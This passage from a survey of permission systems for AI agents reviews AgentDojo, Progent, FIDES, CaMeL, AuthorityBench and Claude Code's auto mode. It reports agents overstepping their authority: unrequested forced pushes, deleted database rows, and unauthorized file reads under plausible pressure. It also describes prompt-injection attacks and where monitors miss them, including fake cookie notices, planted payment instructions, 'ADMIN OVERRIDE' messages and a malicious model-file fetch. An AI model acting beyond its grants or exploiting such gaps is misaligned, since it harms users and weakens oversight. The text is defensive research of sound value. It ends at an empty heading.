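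Zhu and Wang propose giving each new authority a higher number, retiring the old number, and making every affected resource refuse further work that depends on it. The system must also account for messages in transit, since two services can both have empty queues while a job is on its way between them. It then reports the old authority as finished, partly live, or uncertain, and never counts a timeout as success. In their small test suite, already scheduled work still went through after cancellation alone, and also when the number was retired without informing the resources. When the number was retired and the resources were informed, they refused the work. If a provider offers no way to query or block its pending work, the status of the old authority remains permanently uncertain.

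### Granting ahead over a bounded extent

Railways reduce all three problems. They extend an authority early to avoid the wait, reserve the track so the permission doesn't become outdated, and set a fixed end point to limit how far a train can go if a withdrawal never reaches it.

An issuer could similarly give an agent permission for its next 50 calls on a stated list of targets. The 400-call task would then need eight decisions instead of 400. If the agent requests each grant before it has used up the previous one, it waits only for the first.

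An agent must request more authority earlier if it acts faster or the issuer takes longer to answer. To avoid pausing, an agent that takes two actions a second and waits one second for an answer must ask when it has two authorized actions left. A train must also allow for its braking distance, but an agent can usually stop between calls. If a person takes five minutes to answer, the agent would have to ask 600 actions ahead, which is more than the whole task takes. The person would have to approve the full plan at the start, or the agent would have to wait.

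Gray and Cheriton noted that early renewal removes the delay, but idle holders keep sending requests to the server and keep hold of files they aren't using, so others wait unnecessarily. An agent with forty reserved volumes could delay an engineer in the same way, which is a reason to reserve five or ten at a time.

Granting permission in advance suits jobs such as deleting old volumes, moving customer records or paying a batch of approved invoices, where the list of targets is known and the issuer can lock them or the gate can recheck them. The grant can limit the number of actions and how long it remains valid, while a conditional write protects each step by failing if the target is no longer in the expected state.

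Movement authority suits debugging and open-ended research less well, because each result determines the next step, so the agent can't name its targets in advance. An issuer could still give such an agent broad permission to edit and test an isolated copy of the code, then require a fresh check before the result goes live.

Competition for the same target can also invalidate grants. When sixteen workers in Santos-Grueiro's tests held grants to change one record, exactly one succeeded each time, because its change left the other fifteen grants out of date. A queue would have avoided the wasted requests.

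When an agent makes a single large payment, there are no later actions to permit in advance. The agent can wait a second for a fresh check, or five minutes for a person's approval, because the delay occurs only once.

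## Experiments on agents placed behind an external permission layer

Researchers test a permission layer by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the layer, then counting how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. Most of these experiments involve prompt injection, so they measure how well the layer protects an agent that someone has misled. Far fewer test agents that break the rules when nobody is attacking them.

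### What AgentDojo measures

The usual benchmark is AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues count 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, such as sending money to an attacker. The experimenter hides the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read, perhaps the bill, and pairs each user task with every injection task from the same environment.

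A program then checks whether the user got what they asked for, which gives the task completion rate, and whether the attacker did, which gives the attack success rate. Both rates are needed because a gate could stop every attack by refusing every call.

Costa and colleagues checked the results by hand and found that AgentDojo had counted 160 successful attacks on an unprotected agent when only 152 had succeeded. It also sometimes counted an attack as successful even though a gate had blocked the tool call. Differences of a percentage point or two between defences therefore mean little.

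### Current models often resist the standard attack

*aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test of a permission gateway with two 2026 models on the banking tasks. Neither model completed any attacks even without the gateway, so the gateway could not lower the attack success rate. In runs without attacks, the gateway reduced task completion from 100% to 80% on both models because a strict list of approved payees blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee.

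The test had only 20 task-attack pairs per condition, and it used one well-known attack. The models made seven tool calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked all of them. A company that expects new attacks may still want the gateway, but this test can't establish how much protection it would add.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that isolates the gate from the model by assuming that the model has already failed. A program inserts the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one. Some of these attacks fail even without a gate, because the inserted call needs data that the agent hasn't fetched yet.

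### Rules from a company's written policy

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a gate from the kind of policy document that companies already write for their staff. All three work at Corners, a company. Their system has four steps:

1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model converts each clause into candidate rules, using a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times, and a rule needs a majority of the five to survive.
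3. An ordinary program compares each rule with the descriptions of the agent's tools, and repairs or rejects rules that can't work.
4. While the agent works, the gate checks its calls against facts from tool results and the user's own messages.

The gate ignores anything the agent says, so a planted sentence claiming that the user has approved a transfer has no effect. A real confirmation from the user covers one attempt, so the agent has to ask again before retrying.

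Yu and colleagues tested the gate on AgentDojo's banking tasks with gemma-4-26B, an open model that a company can run on its own computers. They also reran Progent, an earlier gate that uses a language model to write new rules for every task.

| Condition | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
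| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| Rules from written policy | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

With only 16 user tasks, the difference between the two gates in the last column could easily be due to chance. The zero also excludes 8 of 288 pairs in which the attack did lesser harm by causing the agent to pay someone already in the account's history, which the policy allows.

The drop in task completion was much larger in the Slack environment. One repair to the rules reduced the number of successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 57.1% to 14.3%. Few companies would keep an agent with that completion rate. Yu and colleagues attribute nearly all such losses to tasks in which the agent has to act on something it has read, such as a web address in a message.

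The gate was also tested on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service under a written policy and has no attacker. With the gate, the share of the agent's changes to airline records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. In a retail version, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of a clause about confirmation, and drops to 36.8% if a customer may confirm several changes at once. The agent also became more reliable at completing the same airline task several times in a row. These results are the best evidence here that a gate can help an agent that nobody is attacking.

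The gate adds only microseconds per decision because it doesn't call a model. For comparison, Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, in which a model reads the whole conversation before each change. Their version increased the average running time by 74%.

### Progent and rules from the user's request

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) derive the rules from the user's request. In their example, a user tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

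1. A language model reads the request and the list of tools, and writes rules for this task. At first the agent may only search for that email.
2. The gate compares each tool call with the rules. It blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else.
3. After a tool returns its result, the model may propose new rules. Alice's list asks for a summary on Slack, so the agent now needs permission to post there.
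4. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they would, someone has to approve them. Otherwise they take effect immediately.

The last step applies attenuation to a set of rules. If a malicious email leads the model to add a rule that allows messages to a stranger, the solver detects that the rule widens the model's permissions, and the change has to wait for approval.

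With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion on AgentDojo fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to Yu and colleagues. The added overhead comes from the model calls that write and update the rules.

Shi and colleagues accepted every request for wider permission in these tests, to simulate a careless user. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the requests, but that experiment assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness and wouldn't approve a payment tool without a limit on the recipient. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, which would at least keep the number of requests low.

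Progent did worse in the rerun on gemma-4-26B, where it reduced task completion without attacks by 16.7 percentage points. The rerun covered only banking and used a much smaller model for both jobs, so it doesn't contradict the original result. It does suggest that a company should test the gate with the model that will write its rules.

### FIDES and the labelling of data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, controls what the agent reads as well as what it does. For example, a user might ask an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar.

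1. Software around each tool labels the data it returns as trusted or untrusted, and records who may read it.
2. FIDES stores the untrusted text and gives the planning model only a name for it, such as "body of email 1".
3. The planner can ask a second model, which has no tools, to read the stored text. If the second model may answer only yes or no, a hostile email can make the answer wrong but can't pass on an instruction.
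4. Before each consequential tool call, a policy check compares the labels with the rules for that tool. One rule might forbid payments once the planner has read untrusted text.

Costa and colleagues ran the 97 user tasks five times with GPT-4o. Of the attacks, 152 succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with the policy checks turned off, and none with them on. The basic agent also had no successful attacks when it ran with the same checks. The checks therefore provided the complete protection, and hiding the text mainly preserved the agent's ability to work under them, as the completion rates without attacks show:

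| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A better model reduced the loss. With o1, which reasons at length before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Each question to the second model adds a turn, which takes time and tokens, and Costa and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce this overhead.

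Some of the failures would remain even with a perfect model, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A rule against following instructions from untrusted text has to block these tasks too.

The experimenters marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels covered every route the attacks could take. A company would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack would come from.

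### CaMeL and plans made in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, plans the whole job before the agent reads any outside material. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design so that software can check plans in advance, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
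3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they restrict where a value can go rather than give the agent access to something. Suppose the job is to read a supplier's quotation and email the price to the finance director. A line hidden in the quotation can't add a second email, because the program is already fixed, but it could still make the second model report the wrong price. If the program took the recipient's address from the quotation, the tag would show where the address came from, and the policy could block the email.

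According to Yu and colleagues' summary of results on AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced attack success to zero for some models. It also lowered task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. In the main configuration, task completion fell from 84% to 77%. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that Python makes CaMeL's plans hard to analyse before they run, partly because a variable can change type and an error can redirect the program.

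Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged about 52 lines of code and five tool calls. The paper's own plans for screen-based tasks averaged 213 lines and 41 calls, and about half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran. Its design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

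The experiments also revealed a new kind of attack. Plans often include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent then clicks it and lands on the attacker's site without leaving its approved plan.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, recovered much of the lost task performance. Their system hides the whole screen from the planner, then reveals only the parts that outsiders can't write to. On an adapted benchmark that mixes websites with desktop programs, the agent completed 86.2% of tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 18.5% for the CaMeL version. No attacks on their system succeeded.

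The system can also accept information from untrusted parts of the screen. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. A component that hasn't been given the post uses trusted sources to work out which answers to expect, and an ordinary program compares them with the name in the post. An attacker can cause the comparison to fail, but can't make the system accept a name they chose. This resembles an issuer checking a fact for itself, except that the trusted sources can include the planning model's general knowledge.

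### AuthorityBench

In *Can Is Not May*, Celebi (2026) tested whether agents stay within their permissions when someone gives them a plausible reason not to. Celebi is affiliated with Plaw, Inc. and Arizona State University. The benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 54 scenarios. In one, an agent may read files only in the user's own folder, but a message says the user has approved reading system files for a diagnostic.

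Celebi ran 7,427 trials with GPT-5.4, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, short of the planned 10,800 because the quota for three of the models ran out. The table gives the share of trials with an unauthorized call under this mild pressure.

| Control | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 18.3% |
| Filter that blocks listed tool names | 16.0% |
| External rules without memory of earlier calls | 0.5% |
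| External rules with memory | 0.0% |

The first figure is an average across models whose rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 40.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. Cruder attempts, such as a message headed "ADMIN OVERRIDE", worked in only 1.7% of trials, because the models usually recognised and refused them. Repeated trials of a scenario nearly always had the same outcome, so the results rest on far fewer independent cases than 7,427.

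Celebi describes the result of zero violations as holding "by construction". The gate blocks every call that breaks the policy, and the benchmark counts a violation only when a call breaks the policy, so any other result would have indicated a bug. The result provides no evidence that the policy is right. If someone had mistakenly given the agent access to every user's folder, the gate would have let it read all of them and the benchmark would still have counted no violations. The benchmark uses simulated tools. It also doesn't measure task completion, so a gate that refused every call would have scored just as well.

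The version without memory is more informative. Under the same mild pressure, it let an unauthorized call through in 3.3% of the trials that tested whether an agent would combine permitted steps into a forbidden result, such as reading a password and then sending it over an approved connection. Celebi also replaced the fixed rules with GPT-5.4 as a judge. It let no unauthorized calls through, but it judged only another copy of GPT-5.4, which seldom tried anything that needed blocking.

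### Who writes the rules

The protection a permission layer provides depends heavily on who writes its rules and what they know, because it can enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. In Shi and colleagues' tests on ASB, hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate to zero, compared with 3.9% for rules written by a model. However, the people who wrote the rules knew which tools to trust. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person without that knowledge could have distinguished the attackers' tools from the real ones, because their names and descriptions were so similar.

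Models that convert a policy document into rules make many mistakes. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the retailer (13%). One retail clause required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have started. A larger model made fewer mistakes of this kind, but one of its rules would have blocked every call the airline agent made.

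An ordinary program can detect these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but it will miss a rule that works and has the wrong meaning. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, one clause required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned it into a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues discovered this by replaying old conversations through the gate, which blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

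Replaying old work is an easy precaution for any company with records, but it mostly reveals rules that refuse too much. Missing rules cause no refusals, and they may be the more common problem. Yu and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system for controlling agents, in which model-written rules for robots reached 95.6% precision but only 71.0% recall. The rules missed far more cases than they wrongly flagged.

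Rules derived from the user's request fail when the request leaves out a detail the rules need. In the rerun of Progent, 12 of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". The user hadn't named an account, so the rules couldn't restrict the payment to the right one and allowed the attacker's account number. The gate built from a written policy blocked these attacks because its rule allowed payments only to people the user had named or had paid before. In the other task, where the account number appeared only in the bill, the same rule also blocked the genuine payment.

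That second case depended on whether the account number on the bill belonged to the supplier. Neither the request nor the policy gave the gate that information, so better wording would not have solved the problem. An issuer with access to a verified register of suppliers could have allowed the real payment and refused the false one.

### No test of all four properties

None of these experiments tested all four properties of the railway pattern together. All the gates are separate from the agent in that ordinary code makes the final decision, but the other properties are only partly present.

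| Design | Does every action need a grant? | Does the issuer check the world for itself? | Is the grant limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Nearly; the AgentDojo tests always allowed harmless reading | No | By tool and settings |
| Yu and colleagues' gate | No; a tool without a rule stays open | Partly, from tool results | A confirmation works once |
| FIDES | Only consequential calls need a check | No; it checks where data came from | By the labels on the data |
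| Seip and colleagues' system | Only consequential actions need a check | Partly, by comparing values with trusted sources | By region of the screen |
| AuthorityBench's gate | Yes, within its scenarios | No; the tools are simulated | By tool, settings and earlier calls |

Yu and colleagues' gate is fairly close to an independent check because it ignores the agent's claims. But its only information comes from the results of tools that the agent chose to use. It has no separate connection to the bank or the airline, whereas a signalling centre has its own detectors on the track.

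The tests also leave out much of what makes permission difficult in practice. AgentDojo's tasks take about five tool calls, so they barely test whether a gate can keep track of a long job or whether frequent requests tire a reviewer. Its simulated data changes only when a tool changes it, so the tests don't cover outside changes, such as an engineer attaching a disk between the check and the deletion. Santos-Grueiro and Zheng et al. did change the facts partway through, but in short staged sequences.

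Most of the attacks were also written in advance. Shi and colleagues did try three attacks aimed at Progent itself, including one from an automated tool that searches for weaknesses, and these raised attack success only slightly. The fake cookie notice suggests that a more patient attacker might learn what the gate permits and find a way to do harm within those limits.

An experiment on the full pattern could use the forty storage volumes. Two groups of agents would do the same long clean-up job while a second program attached disks and let backups fail. One group would rely on its own judgment, and the other would need short-lived grants from an issuer with its own connection to the inventory. The researchers would count how many disks each group wrongly deleted and how many it wrongly kept, and measure how long each group took.

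## Agent permission systems in use and the records they have produced

Staged tests can't show what people do when a permission system keeps interrupting their own work. Much of the published data on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and covers its programming agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent by default required users to approve every file write and shell command, so they couldn't start a large task and leave it running. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most of its plans for individuals and teams so that a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions, does most of the approving.

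### Prompts, rules and sandboxes

With a permission prompt, the agent proposes a command and the program around it holds the command until the user answers. Users can also write rules in advance, either an *allow rule*, which lets matching commands through without a prompt, or a *deny rule*, which always blocks them. In *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's account of three customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use deny rules against commands that delete a folder and its contents.

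A sandbox confines the agent to an isolated area, which removes the need to judge each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, calls this safe but laborious. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users who want neither prompts nor a sandbox can switch on a bypass setting that lets every command run.

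An allow rule that permits any Python command also permits a Python script that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. That figure includes 5% with a rule for any shell command and another 43% with a rule for a whole programming language, which is nearly as broad. The paper also reports that 62% had used the bypass setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

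Where prompts remained, users approved 93% of them according to the March post and 97% according to the August one. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency of people who see many requests to approve them without reading. The rate alone doesn't prove it, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but people often turn down a plan because they prefer another approach, so that figure is weak evidence of their attention to danger. An experimenter can measure that attention only by showing people commands they ought to refuse.

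### How auto mode decides

Auto mode handles each tool call as follows.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, go ahead at once. So do commands that match a narrow allow rule. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later in the version history.
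3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of a sub-agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results that tools returned.
4. A fast filter answers with a single token, block or allow, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs.
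5. If the filter flags the action, the model gets the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason before deciding. That decision is final.
6. A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, with no user to ask, the program ends the session.

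A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, and treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block the deletion, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

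Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action, for example by asserting that the user approved the action earlier. It also withholds tool results, so that text planted in them doesn't reach the classifier. This partly addresses the worry that a sentence able to fool one copy of a model would also fool a second copy reviewing the first. The classifier did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour when Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the tool results.

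The drawback is that the classifier has few facts to work with. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or invented it. By August, Anthropic had added some lookups. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the repository's current status, and before the agent publishes code, it receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These are small, independent checks of current state, like those a railway makes, but they cover only code repositories, so neither would reveal that an engineer had just attached volume 23.

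### Error rates and where they come from

Anthropic's March post gives error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

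The reasoning stage removes most of the mistaken blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. If these rates held for every call in a 400-call task, the filter alone would wrongly block 34 calls, exceeding the limit of twenty. The two stages together would wrongly block only one or two. Anthropic therefore accepted more missed dangerous actions so that the agent could work unattended.

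The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something in the conversation for consent. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A railway-style grant would avoid this mistake because it specifies the action and the target, whereas auto mode has to infer the extent of the agent's authority from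 ordinary conversation.

Delegation creates a similar difficulty. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so anything the agent asks for looks authorized. Auto mode checks the task when the agent delegates it, while the user's request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions at the end, but can then only attach a warning.

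### The same commands put to people and to the classifier

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text was different. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

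Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked six commands that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but 5% of those it missed. The checks therefore tend to miss the same commands, so a company can't multiply their miss rates as if they were independent. A person who saw only a handful of prompts a day might do better than these testers, but the study didn't include that condition.

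Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could also occur because testers who approve without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a wrong approval couldn't destroy their own files, so they had less reason to read the commands than an engineer with a live database. But they also knew researchers were evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. In both cases the danger was plain from the command itself, whereas many real overeager actions are dangerous only in light of what the user wanted.

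The study also does not report how often the classifier mistakenly blocks harmless work. The March figures suggest this is rare, but they come from a different set of commands.

Anthropic paid for the study, published the results and sells the product, which is more attractive if it can run unattended for hours. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about prompt injection, accepts that a classifier works better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points to the 11% of commands that got through and asks for more confirmation from outside the company.

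Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, did some of the testing by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then retested it with attacks it had withheld. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

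#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions include more work that could cause serious harm, and they would look worse even if both methods were equally good. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

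### Codex and prompt injection

Anthropic's August post compares the Full Access and Auto-review modes of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with Claude Code's bypass setting and auto mode. Anthropic commissioned the comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each.

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |
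| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with recent Claude models, permissions bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |

No attacks succeeded under auto mode, but this is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack with no permission check at all. The same thing happened in the banking test of *aiAuthZ*. Codex's two modes provide better evidence that a review layer helps, since attacks succeeded less than a third as often under Auto-review as in the other mode.

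The test has several limits as a comparison of the two companies. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, which left out safeguards in both companies' browser products. Its attackers had tuned the scenarios on an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. Ten repeats of one scenario are also less informative than ten different scenarios, so despite the observed rate of zero, the real success rate on new attacks could still be a few per cent.

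Willison describes an attack that might still work against auto mode, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. The program that fetches them is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, because the command looks like a normal part of the job. A sandbox without network access or secrets would contain the damage. Willison prefers this approach, which keeps agents away from data and tools that could do harm in the wrong hands.

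### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. Among users with fewer than fifty sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work from the time Claude starts until it stops.)

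Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions seldom seem to be emergency stops. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs that need more guidance. Watching also works only for mistakes that someone can undo, since it is too late to interrupt an agent after it has deleted a disk.

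Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops, Claude offered the user a choice of approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The counts also leave out times when it should have asked but didn't.

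Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through its API. It estimates that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified the calls, but it tended to overstate human involvement and couldn't distinguish real actions from tests.

The 0.8% figure is rough, but it matters for the design of a gate. It would be about three calls in a 400-call task, few enough for a person to review properly. The difficulty is identifying those calls before they run. People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. On the simplest tasks, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

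Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The August experiment supports that view. This objection to human approval doesn't apply to a program that checks every action, because fatigue doesn't affect programs.

### Access granted for a task

Agents that work with email, documents and finance systems usually get their access in advance, through OAuth. Microsoft's documentation explains that an agent requests the Mail.Read permission to read a user's mail, and the user or an administrator consents. The permission covers only that user's data, and Microsoft blocks agents from holding powers over a whole organisation. But consent applies to a type of access, so the agent doesn't need to ask again before opening each message.

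Agents accumulate permissions. Staykov's *Your Agent Is Becoming the Crown Jewel* gives the example of an agent, Aria, that starts with two permissions and within about three months works across the company's documents, service desk and finance system. People approve each step, but Aria's creators never planned for one agent to hold all that access.

The Model Context Protocol makes it easier to connect agents to tools, so there are more connections to govern. Microsoft warns that the programs offering tools through the protocol are easy to create and can spread without proper access control. Fixed roles don't solve this well because an agent's needs change as it works. A company can instead send all this traffic through a gate, as Gusto does with a proxy that restricts the tools and inspects prompts. Auto mode makes its decisions within the proxy's limits.

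#### Narrowing access partway through

In October 2026, Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, announced Microsoft controls that can reduce an agent's access during a task. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes three parts:

- *Dynamic Permissions* limits an agent's authority to its assignment and the time needed to complete it. The agent can't receive any right that the employee responsible for it lacks.
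- *Dynamic Agent Risk* continually assesses the agent's activity, using signals from accounts, devices, data and networks.
- *Dynamic Conditional Access* uses that assessment to narrow the agent's access or require a person's approval.

If an agent checking expense claims opens a document from an untrusted source, the system could remove the agent's right to change records but let it keep reading them, so that it can still finish its report. At the highest level of risk, the company could isolate the agent or stop it. Restricting an agent in this way resembles shortening a train's movement authority, except that the decision depends mainly on the agent's behaviour rather than on something on the track.

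Risk scoring restricts an agent only if it is connected to enforcement. Microsoft's security guidance warns that a system can record an agent as high risk and keep issuing it access tokens. To prevent this, administrators need a policy that blocks high-risk agents.

The product also doesn't yet do everything in the design. Bradley (2026) tried the preview on 17 November and describes it in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*. It was meant to find and correct excessive permissions, but it didn't support many types of resource, and some applications returned "Unable to check". Bradley also describes a feature that lets administrators list pairs of roles that no single identity may hold. A company could use it to stop the agent that creates invoices from also approving payments, which addresses the danger of an agent combining powers from two sources. The same week, Microsoft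 (2026) announced a preview that extends temporary, just-in-time access to AI agents, so they don't need to hold powerful roles permanently.

### Scores on the four properties

| System | Does every action need a grant? | Is the issuer separate from the agent? | Does the issuer check the world for itself? | Is the grant bounded, with stopping as the default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, prompts | File writes and shell commands, unless an allow rule matches | Yes, a person | Only if the person looks | Yes, one command at a time |
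| Claude Code, auto mode | Not for reading or project edits | Yes, though it is a model from the same company | A few facts about code repositories | One action at a time, but with limits inferred from conversation |
| Codex, Auto-review | Not reported | An automatic reviewer | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sandbox | No, the agent acts freely inside | Yes, the operator | No | By place |
| OAuth permission | No, one consent covers many actions | Yes, a user or administrator | No | By type of access |
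| Microsoft's October design | No, a permission covers a task | Yes | It monitors the agent more than the target | By task and duration |

The Codex row is mostly empty because Anthropic's comparison measured how often attacks succeeded, not how the reviewer works. Many of the other systems separate the issuer from the agent, but few independently check the state of the world. A person asked to approve deleting volume 23 could check in the cloud console whether it is attached, but the approval figures suggest that few would.

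### What organisations report

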